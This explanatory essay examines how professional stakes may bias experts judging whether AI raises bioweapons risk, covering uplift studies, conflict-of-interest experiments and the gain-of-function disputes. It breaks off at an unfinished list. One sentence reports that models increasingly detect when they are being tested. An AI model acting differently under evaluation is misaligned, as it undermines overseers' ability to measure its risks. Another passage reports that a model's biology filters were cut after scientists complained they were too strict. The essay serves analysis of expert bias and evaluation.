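# Professional stakes of life scientists and the biodefense establishment in debates over AI and biological weapons

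## The specialists in the debate and what each group stands to gain or lose

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill people or make them ill. The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, bans states from developing or possessing them but has no system for verifying compliance. Attacks have been rare. Governments ask a fairly small circle of people whether they will stay rare now that AI systems can explain laboratory methods and design proteins. The circle includes virologists and other life scientists, arms-control institutions, companies that sell biodefense (vaccines, drugs and sensors against biological attack), and specialists in biosecurity (preventing the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms) who work for AI companies or receive funding from them. These people know the subject best, but their jobs, budgets, research freedoms and reputations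 depend partly on which answer prevails.

### What the specialists are arguing about

The dispute is over how much AI raises the chance of a serious biological attack, and it involves two kinds of AI model. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are general systems that learn mainly from text. They can collect scattered knowledge, turn it into a step-by-step procedure and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genes or whole genomes. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Determining a single structure used to take months or years of laboratory work. Users of these tools need to know what to ask. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience,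 looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little of the results.

At a 2025 roundtable, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), some experts feared that language models would make biological weapons easier to develop for people with little training. Others were more concerned that design tools would expand what skilled people could attempt. These risks are becoming harder to separate because AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) can now operate design tools for users. There is little research on how much this helps novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped prepare.

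Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can accomplish with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model, give a comparable group only the internet, and set both the same task. Making a weapon for such a study could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers almost always substitute a harmless task, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

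Even a precise measurement of uplift would not show how likely an attack is, because that also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether they can get materials, avoid detection and release the agent effectively. Help with one step matters most when that step is what stops people. Perfect help with a step that only one in a hundred would-be attackers can manage lets through a hundred times as many, compared with about a ninth more if nine in ten already manage it. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a chemical weapon, and released it on the Tokyo subway by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips. The attack killed 14 people, but it could have killed hundreds if the cult had turned the liquid into an aerosol, as it first planned.

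In its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. A month earlier, a Stanford team had reported using generative AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Specialists still disagree about the risk, partly because an attacker also needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple dozen biological attacks ever, too few to show what has been stopping people. Evaluations are also hard to interpret because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, governments keep much of the relevant information secret, and results can be mixed. In a trial of Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz (2026)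 quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Much of the debate is about whether a lack of knowledge stops potential attackers. A skeptic can point out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Many people have the skill, but almost none of them use it this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that the same person has rarely had both the skill and the wish to kill, and that a powerful model would give the skill to people who have only the wish.

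Some of the disagreement is between people who are discussing different things. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares two expert reports on AI and biology that present the risk with very different urgency. The reports concentrate on different parts of the field. The one by the US National Academies dealt with design tools, which it found unable to produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. Informed people could therefore disagree sharply about the risk even if none of them had anything to gain or lose.

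### Four groups, and pulls in both directions

But they do have stakes, which are things a person or institution gains or loses depending on which view of the risk prevails. The table shows what one would expect from each group's position alone, without considering what its members have said or done.

| Group | Stake | Pull toward skepticism | Pull toward alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and other life scientists | Freedom to experiment, grants, access to AI models and data | Belief in a large risk brings new limits on research, data and tools | Scrutiny moves from laboratories to software; money flows to work on outbreaks |
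| Arms-control institutions | Mandate, donor support, the standing of treaties | Loud warnings can feed suspicion between states; new AI bodies may take over the subject | A new threat is a reason for talks, staff and funds |
| Biodefense contractors | Government contracts | Novel agents make products against known agents look outdated | A larger threat supports a larger budget |
| Biosecurity staff in or paid by AI companies | Salary, shares, repeat contracts, influence inside the company | A high risk rating delays releases, turns away customers and invites regulation | Danger is a sign of power, and it justifies the safety team |

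Life scientists mainly stand to lose freedom in their work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post story from August 2026, reports that many scientists fear overly strict regulation. The Trump administration had just issued a policy on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property, and some scientists thought it vague enough to impede legitimate studies. AI companies also restrict how scientists can use their models. Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its most powerful model by about 85 percent after researchers complained that the filters were too strict, but Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology remained off limits. Virologists thus have a practical reason to call the risk small, since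 a small risk would hardly justify such rules.

Covid-19 gave virologists an opposing incentive, to emphasize the risk from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that President Trump's officials favor the view that the virus escaped from a laboratory in China during gain-of-function work. The whole field has faced closer scrutiny since the pandemic, and a virologist who says that the new danger lies in software gives regulators something other than laboratories to examine.

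Individual life scientists do not consistently side with either interest. Claus Wilke, whose job is developing AI systems for protein design, has argued that physics and biology make a virus that is both very lethal and very contagious unlikely, whoever or whatever designs it. Belshaw (2026), in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, quotes Wilke citing experience in designing viruses on a computer as a reason to listen. That experience is a good reason, but new limits on AI in biology would also hurt Wilke's own work. David Relman, a Stanford professor of medicine who worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House, told the Post he was "very frustrated" and warned of a massive collective-action problem.

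Arms-control institutions, which include the bodies that serve the treaties and nonprofits such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological dangers, could lose relevance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on September 24, 2026, the day of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, urges the two leaders to start work on AI and bioweapons if the AI companies' reports are correct. Its full title adds that perception, rather than capability, may drive the risk. If so, diplomats have work to do even if the models are less capable than reported. That conclusion suits an organization that tries to get governments to talk, but the argument may still be sound. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued similarly in a paper for the 2025 roundtable that a state may begin an arms race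 if it believes its rivals are developing AI-optimized weapons. Anyone who takes this seriously also has a reason to keep warnings restrained, because an exaggerated warning could create the perception it describes.

The contractors' interest looks simplest. They sell to governments, and governments buy more when they are afraid. A new threat would be especially welcome to contractors now, because their US market is weakening. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that US biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and then dipped, and the administration has proposed further cuts.

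Yet whether a particular company gains depends on which threat the government believes in. A maker of a vaccine against a known agent does not obviously profit if officials conclude that AI will let attackers design agents that the vaccine cannot stop. Restrictions on AI design tools would also hurt companies that use them to develop drugs. Other sellers may win the new market instead. OpenAI, for example, which develops models that cause the worry, has briefed officials on biological risk and aims to give them a special version of its GPT model for biodefense, called Rosalind.

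Staff at AI companies work for employers who benefit from looking both powerful and safe. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits one underlying model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, and says that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to release it to everyone as Fable. Biomedical organizations can apply for the less restricted version, Mythos. Describing the safeguards as strong also suggests that the model is powerful enough to need them. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in a newsletter that the left-wing site Portside reposted as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), asked whether warnings of doom were a ploy to raise a valuation before a share listing, and answered that the truth probably lies somewhere in the middle.

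Warnings can lose a company customers, which is evidence against the theory that they are a marketing ploy. A specialist who concludes that a model has crossed a danger threshold commits the company to filters, and filters drive away paying scientists, as the complaints to Anthropic showed. Companies also do not always choose the more alarming interpretation. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users might have been seeking help toward biological weapons, two of them involving gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the cases were not evidence of imminent threats from people using Claude. A company trying only to advertise how dangerous its model was would not have written that, although the statement might have been meant to reassure customers.

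Employees' personal stakes can also conflict with their company's. A biosecurity team gains staff and influence if colleagues believe the danger is real, but its members' shares may rise in value if the product ships on time. An outside evaluator who depends on repeat contracts has to stay on good terms with the company while keeping the credibility that makes the evaluation worth buying.

### Why a stake is not yet a bias

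Bias is a systematic shift in judgment away from what the evidence supports. A stake in the outcome may cause bias, but even a large stake doesn't always do so, and people without one can also judge badly. A conflict of interest exists when someone trusted to judge impartially has a stake in the verdict. It exists even if the verdict is correct, which is why the usual remedy is to disclose it.

The Future of Life Institute, for example, paid for the 2025 roundtable and the resulting report, and the Federation of American Scientists disclosed this near the front of the report. Chaudhry, an employee of the institute, wrote one of the three background papers. Much of the paper is alarming, as one would expect from the funder's stake. But Chaudhry also told participants that tests up to then had found only marginal help from AI, and that much of the dangerous knowledge was already in the literature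 and on the internet. The rest of the paper may still be biased, but a reader who dismissed it on seeing the funder's name would have missed an accurate account of evidence against the funder's concern.

People's motives also cannot settle whether AI greatly raises the risk, because some people gain if the world believes it does and others gain if the world believes it does not. If having a stake were enough to refute a claim, both claims would be false, which is impossible because they contradict each other. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help to create a bioweapon. The researcher's employer sells AI, but whether the warning is right depends on biology, which people with no connection to Google can check.

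Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists lists the small number of people who understand both AI and biology among the field's basic difficulties. Most of them work for a laboratory, a company, a government or an organization that raises money for work on the subject, so listening only to people with nothing at stake would exclude most of these experts.

Professional interests can pull virologists in either direction. If a skeptical virologist is protecting research and an alarmed one is deflecting blame, the theory of motive fits whatever virologists say and predicts nothing. To find evidence of bias, researchers have to specify in advance which way a stake should pull a particular person or group, then compare their views with those of similar people who lack the stake. Even a clear difference might be a selection effect, since people who already feared engineered pandemics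 may have sought jobs at AI companies because of that fear. Experiments in other fields avoid this problem because researchers can assign the interest themselves. Statements against interest, which would hurt the speaker if others accepted them, are also informative because the obvious motive cannot explain them.

A specialist's stake in a claim matters more when the claim is hard to check. When a scientist publishes a method and its results, others can repeat the work, so the scientist's interests matter less. Claims about biological risk are harder to check. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators report their results in varying detail, and sometimes withhold them entirely because publication could help an attacker. The secrecy may be justified, but it means outsiders have to trust people who have something to gain or lose.

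## How an interest can shift an expert's judgment, and how to test for it

Most of those people could be honest and still reach conclusions affected by their interests. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes a doctor who knows which treatment pays better but sincerely puts patients first, and so asks which one is best for them. If the evidence is unclear, the doctor can honestly conclude that the better-paid treatment is also the better one. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

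An interest can lead an expert to read ambiguous evidence in a biased way. Loyalty to colleagues, fear of losing funding, and earlier decisions about which questions to study and who gets to study them can also shift an expert's judgment.

### Reading the evidence for one's own side

The best experiment on working professionals comes from forensic psychology. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score sex offenders' files on two standard risk-assessment tools. A lawyer met the experts for about 15 minutes and told a randomly chosen half that they were working for the prosecution and the rest that they were working for the defense. Everyone scored the same main files. Only four guessed that the job was fake, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

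One of the tools measures psychopathy, and a score of 30 or more is usually considered dangerous. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defense. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as if they had met in court. The prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of the pairs, compared with the less than 3 percent that ordinary disagreement would produce. When the participants later saw how their scores compared, they still thought other people were the ones vulnerable to bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, while older and younger experts suspected each other.

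The experts were randomly assigned to a side, so the gap cannot be a selection effect. But the gap was an average, and Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed the bias. Knowing who hired an expert therefore isn't enough to tell whether that expert's score is biased.

The gap was smaller on the second tool, which leaves less to the expert's discretion. This suggests that judgments about AI and biological weapons may be vulnerable to the same bias, because there is no scoring manual for the probability of an engineered pandemic. But the forensic experts worked alone for a day on files that nobody else would check, while a biosecurity specialist who publishes an opinion can expect critics.

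Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's account of sexual abuse was credible. They randomly assigned each participant a client, either the defense, the accessory prosecution (which represents the victim) or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defense put more weight on evidence against the account than those working for the accessory prosecution.

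Half of the participants used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that intelligence analysts use to check each piece of evidence against every possible explanation, but it did not significantly reduce the slant. The study is weaker evidence than the Murrie experiment because it had fewer participants than the 206 planned, and more than half were still students. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that tried to create a bias with letters from the opposing sides, which worked in only one set. Being assigned a side can evidently bias experts, but it doesn't always, and telling them to consider other explanations does not reliably help.

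### Loyalty and the fear of losing work

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company hires them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a major accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half read that they were working for the company, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those assigned to the investor. The difference was modest, and the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. However, the client was imaginary, and the participants had good reason to be careful because all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

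The same researchers then tested whether people believe their own side's case. They put 112 volunteers in groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated the sale of a fictional company. Afterward, each agent confidentially estimated the company's value and earned a bonus if the estimate came close to the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Even with this reason to be accurate, the sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had added about $0.9 million to their estimates, and the buyers' agents thought it had taken off about $0.1 million.

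Some agents received a flat fee, some received a share of the outcome, and some could hope for more work from the same client. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from their client's success, sided with the client. Pay did affect the advice clients saw. About half of the agents in the first two groups endorsed their client's valuation, but only 17 percent of those hoping for more work did. Most of the changes this last group proposed moved the price further in the client's favor. In another experiment, Moore and colleagues varied how well agents knew their clients and found no significant effect on the private estimates.

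The finding about loyalty probably applies to biological risk better than the finding about money. Virologists and AI company staff belong to groups with a side in the argument, even if they own no shares and need no grant. The weak effect of pay on private beliefs is not very reassuring, because the sums in the experiment were a few dollars, whereas a scientist may depend on one funder for a whole laboratory. Each of these experiments also had only 56 agents, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

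### Who chooses the question, and who takes the job

Careful reading doesn't help much if an interested party has chosen which evidence is available. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on how the results of drug and medical device studies vary with the funder. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Standard quality checks did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment.

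A sponsor can influence a well-run study by choosing its question and design, as the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) points out. For example, a company can test its drug against a weak rival. Companies might also get better results because they fund trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that both happen, and removed their influence by looking at trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Overall, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

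Most of that gap came from selective publication. Trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and the gap narrowed after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Registration could also help with studies of AI and biological weapons, because their designers also choose whom to test, what to compare the model with and which results to release. However, drug researchers can look for missing trials in regulators' records, while outsiders have no comparable way to count secret studies of dangerous biology. Drug trials also measure whether patients get better, whereas a study of AI uplift usually measures success at a harmless substitute task, and someone has to judge what that implies about an attack. An interest can influence that judgment as well as the study's design and the release of its results.

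An employer can also get the opinions it wants by hiring people who already hold them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of 206 American forensic psychologists about their views on the death penalty and whose requests they would accept in capital cases. Eighteen would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 9, those 18 had an average support for the death penalty of 2.0, compared with 3.3 for the 140 who would work for anyone. Another 42, who averaged 2.7, would take no capital cases.

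Most of these psychologists were willing to work for either side, so the sorting was limited. Sorting is probably much stronger in the life sciences, since someone who thinks experiments on dangerous viruses are reckless is unlikely to make a living from them. The opinions people bring to such jobs may be mistaken, but the salary didn't cause them.

### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosing an expert's conflict of interest is supposed to let listeners discount the expert's advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by having students guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Their advisers examined it closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was too high.

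In the experiment reported in Cain's dissertation, people guessed the value of jars that held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested $16.48, and those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16. When the conflict was disclosed to the guessers, the suggestions rose to $24.16. The gap between the advice and the guessers' estimates widened by only about $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4, and their errors were larger than without the disclosure. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once the listener has been warned. They may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

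Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found a similar result with house prices. In a direct replication, Sah again found that disclosure made the advice more biased, with little or no effect on the listeners' estimates. But Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers see their work as putting clients first. Many scientists and public health officials would describe their work in similar terms, so disclosure may do more good among them than it did among the students in the coin-jar experiment.

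Officials who take advice in person may also feel pressure to follow it when the adviser admits a conflict of interest. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers gained if people chose the worse of two lotteries. Among people who received the bad advice, 52 percent followed it when the adviser kept the conflict secret, and 81 percent when the adviser admitted it. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward about refusing it. The pressure was much weaker when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict privately, which is an argument for letting a third party report experts' interests.

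Several experiments in which disclosure worked well also gave listeners feedback or let them punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker object that these conditions made lying unrealistically easy to detect. A dishonest estimate of the risk of a biological catastrophe would be extremely hard to detect. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 2 percent a year, and another puts it at 0.2 percent. The probability of ten years without an attack is about 82 percent under the first estimate and 98 percent under the second. Ten years without an attack would therefore favor the second estimate by only 1.2 to 1, even though the two differ tenfold. The first expert could also say, perhaps correctly, that the warnings had helped to prevent an attack.

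With so little feedback, experts have little chance to discover a bias in their own estimates or listeners to learn how much to discount them. Narrower predictions are easier to check. For example, an expert's prediction that next year's models will help beginners complete a particular laboratory task can be tested as soon as those models are released.

### How much to discount an interested expert

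Loewenstein and colleagues note that listeners cannot discount advice properly without some idea of how the interest affects the adviser. The example below uses illustrative numbers to show what listeners would need to know. Nobody has measured these numbers for biosecurity specialists.

Suppose the risk is either high or low, and a listener initially thinks the two are equally likely. A disinterested expert sounds the alarm with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. The alarm is four times as likely when the risk is high, so hearing it moves the listener's odds to 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance that the risk is high.

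An expert who profits from alarm raises the alarm with probability 0.95 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. The ratio is about 1.6, so this expert's alarm moves even odds of high risk only to about 1.6 to 1, or 61 percent. The same expert offers reassurance with probability 0.05 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low, so reassurance favors low risk by 8 to 1. The last row of the table reverses the numbers for an expert who profits from reassurance.

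| Expert | Chance of an alarm if risk is high | Chance of an alarm if risk is low | Chance of high risk after an alarm | Chance of high risk after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| Profits from alarm | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% | 11% |
| Profits from reassurance | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% | 39% |

A listener who ignored the second expert's alarm would lose information, because the alarm should raise their estimate from 50 percent to 61. Three such alarms would together count for about as much as one from a disinterested expert if the three experts reached their views independently, which colleagues in the same office usually don't do.

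The effect also depends on the listener's starting estimate. If the listener initially puts the chance of high risk at 10 percent, the disinterested expert's alarm raises it to 31 percent, while the interested expert's alarm raises it to only 15 percent.

The most dangerous mistake is to get the direction of the interest wrong, which is easy to do with virologists because they have reasons to lean either way. If a virologist benefits from raising alarm but a listener thinks the virologist benefits from reassuring people, the listener will treat a warning as a statement against the virologist's own interest. The listener will then put the chance of high risk at 89 percent, when the warning justifies only 61 percent.

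### Tests for the AI case

Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in virology or jobs at AI companies, so they have to rely on comparisons, and each comparison has at least one rival explanation.

| What to examine | What would suggest that the stake matters | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Statements against interest | People seldom make claims that would cost them something | The evidence may really favor their side |
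| Views before and after a change of job | Opinions move toward the new employer's interest | The person learned something new, or moved because of a change of mind |
| People with similar training and different stakes | Opinions differ in the direction of the stakes | People with different views chose different work |
| Private and public views | People favor their employer's interest more in public | Secrecy rules, or caution about alarming the public |
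| Results by funder | Findings tend to suit whoever paid | Funders asked different questions |

Statements against interest are also evidence about the risk itself, like the 8 to 1 reassurance in the example. They are most convincing when the speaker clearly stands to lose by making them and no other audience rewards them. An AI company employee who criticizes the company's safeguards may annoy management but gain standing among safety researchers, and the gain could be larger than the loss.

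When an expert changes jobs, the most useful evidence is what they wrote before the new job was a prospect. If people become more or less alarmed soon after they leave a company, the job may have been influencing what they said. But people who leave because they disagree with the company would show the same pattern, so it helps to know why they left.

Comparisons between people with similar training work best within a narrow field. Virologists who do gain-of-function experiments share most of their knowledge with virologists who don't, but the two groups would lose different amounts from new restrictions. A comparison between virologists and software engineers would not separate the effect of stakes from the effect of expertise.

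Anonymous interviews can reveal that people are holding back in public. But a specialist who gives the same answer in private, though probably sincere, may still be biased. The agents who advised the buyers and sellers of the fictional company gave slanted estimates privately, even though money depended on their accuracy, because they had come to believe their own side's case.

Comparisons by funder should follow Oostrom's method as far as possible and use studies of the same question about similar models. They should also include unpublished results, which are much easier to include if evaluators have a contractual right to publish without the client's approval.

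## Virologists' public record in the gain-of-function disputes

Virologists were arguing about security long before AI became part of the debate. Since 2011 they have argued mostly about their own experiments, so it is clear what they stood to lose. They made their case in journals, interviews and podcasts that anyone can check.

Biologists routinely use gain-of-function methods, for example to make viruses that attack tumors. The disputes concern a small number of experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, estimates in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do this work.

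### The bird flu papers

Only about 600 people had confirmed infections with H5N1 bird flu between 1997 and early 2013, but the virus seemed to kill more than half of them. Virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to spread among mammals. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* describes how two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to find out. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the flu virus behind the 2009 pandemic. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands altered an H5N1 strain and passed it repeatedly from ferret to ferret. Both viruses spread between ferrets through the air, and Fouchier's needed as few as five mutations to do so. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus this way died, but he called it probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make.

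In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that journals leave out the details needed to copy the viruses. Ten days later three NIH leaders, including Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, defended the work in the Washington Post. When the board met again in 2012, Collins and Fauci argued in person for publication. *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern* (Kelle and Dando, 2026) reports that the board backed full publication of one revised paper unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6.

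NIH had paid for both studies, so Collins and Fauci were defending their own agency's decision. That doesn't prove they swayed the vote, because the papers had changed since December and there was a serious public health case for publishing them. Imperiale, a board member, found that case compelling, while another member, David Relman, thought the risk of publishing was too high. The virologists who did such experiments voluntarily paused them for most of 2012, which delayed their own research.

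### Rival groups and a funding pause

In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and a co-author argued that every such experiment has a small chance of infecting a laboratory worker and starting a pandemic, and that safer methods could answer the same questions. That July about 20 people, mostly academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to press for change. The timing helped them, because a laboratory accident had just put dozens of government workers at risk of anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus had turned up in an NIH storage room. Some members of this Cambridge Working Group wanted a moratorium, while others thought that went too far. Their statement called for curbs on experiments that could create pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been rigorously assessed. Hundreds of scientists signed it.

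Many virologists took offense. On a podcast sponsored by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University announced a rival website, Scientists for Science, to say that "we don't agree with the fact that we need a risk-benefit." A co-host wondered whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like." The site's statement was milder, expressing confidence in existing safety standards and calling for open debate. It also drew hundreds of signatures.

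Racaniello's reason was that nobody knows in advance which research will prove useful. This is a fair objection to quantifying the benefits, but it can't show that they exceed the risks, which are also hard to predict. One would expect virologists to refuse such an assessment whether they were protecting their freedom to experiment or sincerely believed in basic research, and many probably have both motives.

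Later in 2014 the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. The pause lasted until 2017 and also held up harmless work. Undark reports that Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all laboratory work on seasonal flu. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois waited months for a grant to study a strain Brooke describes as low-risk. In 2017 biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to Seema Lakdawala's laboratory to confiscate weakened flu viruses. Lakdawala hired a lawyer after a call from the FBI, and says the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses weren't dangerous. The university says it followed all appropriate protocols.

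After the pause, risky proposals went to a federal committee whose members were anonymous. In 2018, Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University asked to test whether certain mutations helped H7N9, another bird flu virus, spread between ferrets. The review took three years and ended in a refusal. Another researcher applied in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened coronavirus. The committee turned the proposal down in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

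Yet hardly any research went through this process. Kelle and Dando cite a count of only four projects, which doesn't fit what biosafety professionals say about how much of this work is done. The review was slow and confusing for the few scientists who went through it, and it may have missed others whose work should have been reviewed.

### The virologists' case after Covid-19

Covid-19 raised the stakes for virologists because the pandemic began in Wuhan, where a laboratory had used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses. If the virus came from that laboratory, virologists had helped to cause millions of deaths. In March 2020 a group of scientists wrote in The Lancet that the evidence overwhelmingly favored a wildlife origin. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* calls this consensus "tenuous at best," but adds that mainstream scientific opinion still favors a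 natural origin. Several US agencies lean toward a laboratory leak, with low or moderate confidence.

In January 2023, more than 150 virologists, including Goodrum and Lowen, defended their field in *Virology under the Microscope*. They argue that the best evidence points to an animal origin for Covid-19, so the pandemic is a poor reason for new restrictions. They describe gain-of-function as an ordinary and valuable method. They say that very few experiments could make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic, and that universities, funders and journals already review those few. They accept that some experiments are too risky to do, but warn that rules that are "redundant with current practice or overly cumbersome" would slow the response to new viruses and could leave people more vulnerable. They think scientists with the relevant expertise should decide such matters, and that Congress should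 oversee those decisions but not legislate them.

The warning that tighter rules would be redundant holds only if the existing rules caught the work they were supposed to catch. Four reviews may be about what one would expect if virologists are right that risky experiments are very rare, but if the biosafety professionals are right, the rules were missing much of that work.

The commentary's list of useful gain-of-function experiments is also weaker support than it looks, because only two of its 22 entries, the bird flu papers and a 2015 study of a bat coronavirus, are of the disputed kind. Most of the others, such as insulin from bacteria and freeze-resistant plants, have nothing to do with pandemics, and even Lipsitch accepts that the method is valuable in general. One entry is a 1998 experiment that used an altered mousepox virus to make mice infertile. Three years later, an Australian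 team that included two of the same researchers, still looking for a way to control mice, accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals.

The commentary includes long declarations of interest. Some signers had founded companies or held patents, and others advised or took money from drug makers such as Moderna, Pfizer and Gilead. These ties may not lead anyone to favor looser rules, since fear of a pandemic also increases demand for vaccines. Research funding is a more relevant stake, and the large majority of signers name NIH in the separate list of funders. The declarations don't cover what signers would lose if new rules stopped their experiments. Pekosz, Brooke, Lakdawala and Sutton, who all signed, knew from experience what badly drawn rules can do and also had more to lose than most. The signers included the editors in chief of all three journals that published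 the commentary.

### The ban on federal funding

Senator Rand Paul's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would let a board appointed by the president block federal funding for risky research. President Trump acted before Congress did. In May 2025 he ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to design a new oversight system.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Nature that the order defined the research so broadly "that it bans all virology research." The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson ridiculed this in Biosafety Now's *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research*, pointing out that virology includes far more than gain-of-function work. Reason (2025) reported that NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments that July, far short of all virology research. But about half of the projects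 involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. Scientists don't usually consider tuberculosis a pandemic threat, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against pathogens without using the pathogens themselves.

The replacement rules arrived in July 2026, almost a year late. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research on a biological agent is dangerous gain-of-function if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

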